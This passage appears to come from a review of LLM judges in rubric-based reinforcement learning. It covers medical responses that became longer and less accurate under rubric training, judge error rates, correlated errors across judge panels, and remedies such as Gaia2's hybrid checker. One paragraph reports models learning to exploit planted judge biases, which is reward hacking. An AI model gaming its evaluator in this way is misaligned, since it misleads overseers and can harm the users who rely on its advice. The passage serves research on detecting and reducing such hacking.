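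The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They marked a multi-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only some of its parts, credited the response with claims it never made, or accepted a response that was only on topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one.

To find out what the rubric left out, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model's responses from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

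The rubrics plausibly explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid or on whether its claims were true. After training, the responses met more of the criteria for what to include and slightly fewer of those for avoidance and truth. They also became much longer and contained more false claims. An expert can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but not every way an answer might mislead. Good medical advice is an open concept in this sense, and a rubric is a proxy for it.

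This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a website that increases revenue at the expense of its users' well-being, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The panel consists of language models, which may rate long answers lower than patients would. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once, and they describe the link between the rubrics and the decline as a correlation. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench to the end, but HealthBench also uses rubrics that mostly give points for content, so its scores may not reflect the same faults.

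Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies from step to step. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubrics before training. Mahmoud and colleagues decide when to stop training by measuring the probability the model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers when given only the question. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, and it doesn't require a second judge. It can show that training has stopped helping by the rubric's standard, but it can't detect a criterion that the rubric lacks.

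### Errors that judges share

Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on competition mathematics in which a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. The signal factor *J* is therefore about 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the rule-based checker. Some model judges are too strict instead, including a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

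Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases to study how models learn to exploit them. According to Gupta and Joshi's account, models began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. An automated auditor that read the training logs flagged all six affected runs.

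Using several judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because judges learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes. If nine judges were each wrong on 20% of cases independently, a majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent ones. This also limits how far one can trust a panel such as Mahmoud and colleagues', even though its members come from different companies.

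A judge can still be useful without being especially accurate. Gupta and Joshi mention a judge with a checklist that did worse than specialised reward models on a standard test of judging but produced better models when used for training. In another study, training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the model, while training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left it worse than before training. For assessing tone, relevance or the soundness of medical advice, the alternative to a model judge is usually a person or a crude proxy.

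Giving the judge a small, definite question also helps. In the access-control experiment, a judge that only picked out the cited features did no measurable harm. *Gaia2*, by Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), applies this approach to agents that use simulated phone apps. Its checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of required actions. Code checks the order and timing of the actions and any detail with one right value, such as an identification number. A judge with a rubric assesses only flexible details, such as the text of a message.

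Froger and colleagues compared this checker with a judge that assessed the whole run alone, using 450 human-labelled runs. The combined checker matched the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successes. The judge alone matched them 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were successes. The combination works well here because a task such as booking a cab consists largely of details with one right value. The judge would have to assess almost all of a condolence letter, since hardly any of its details have one right value.
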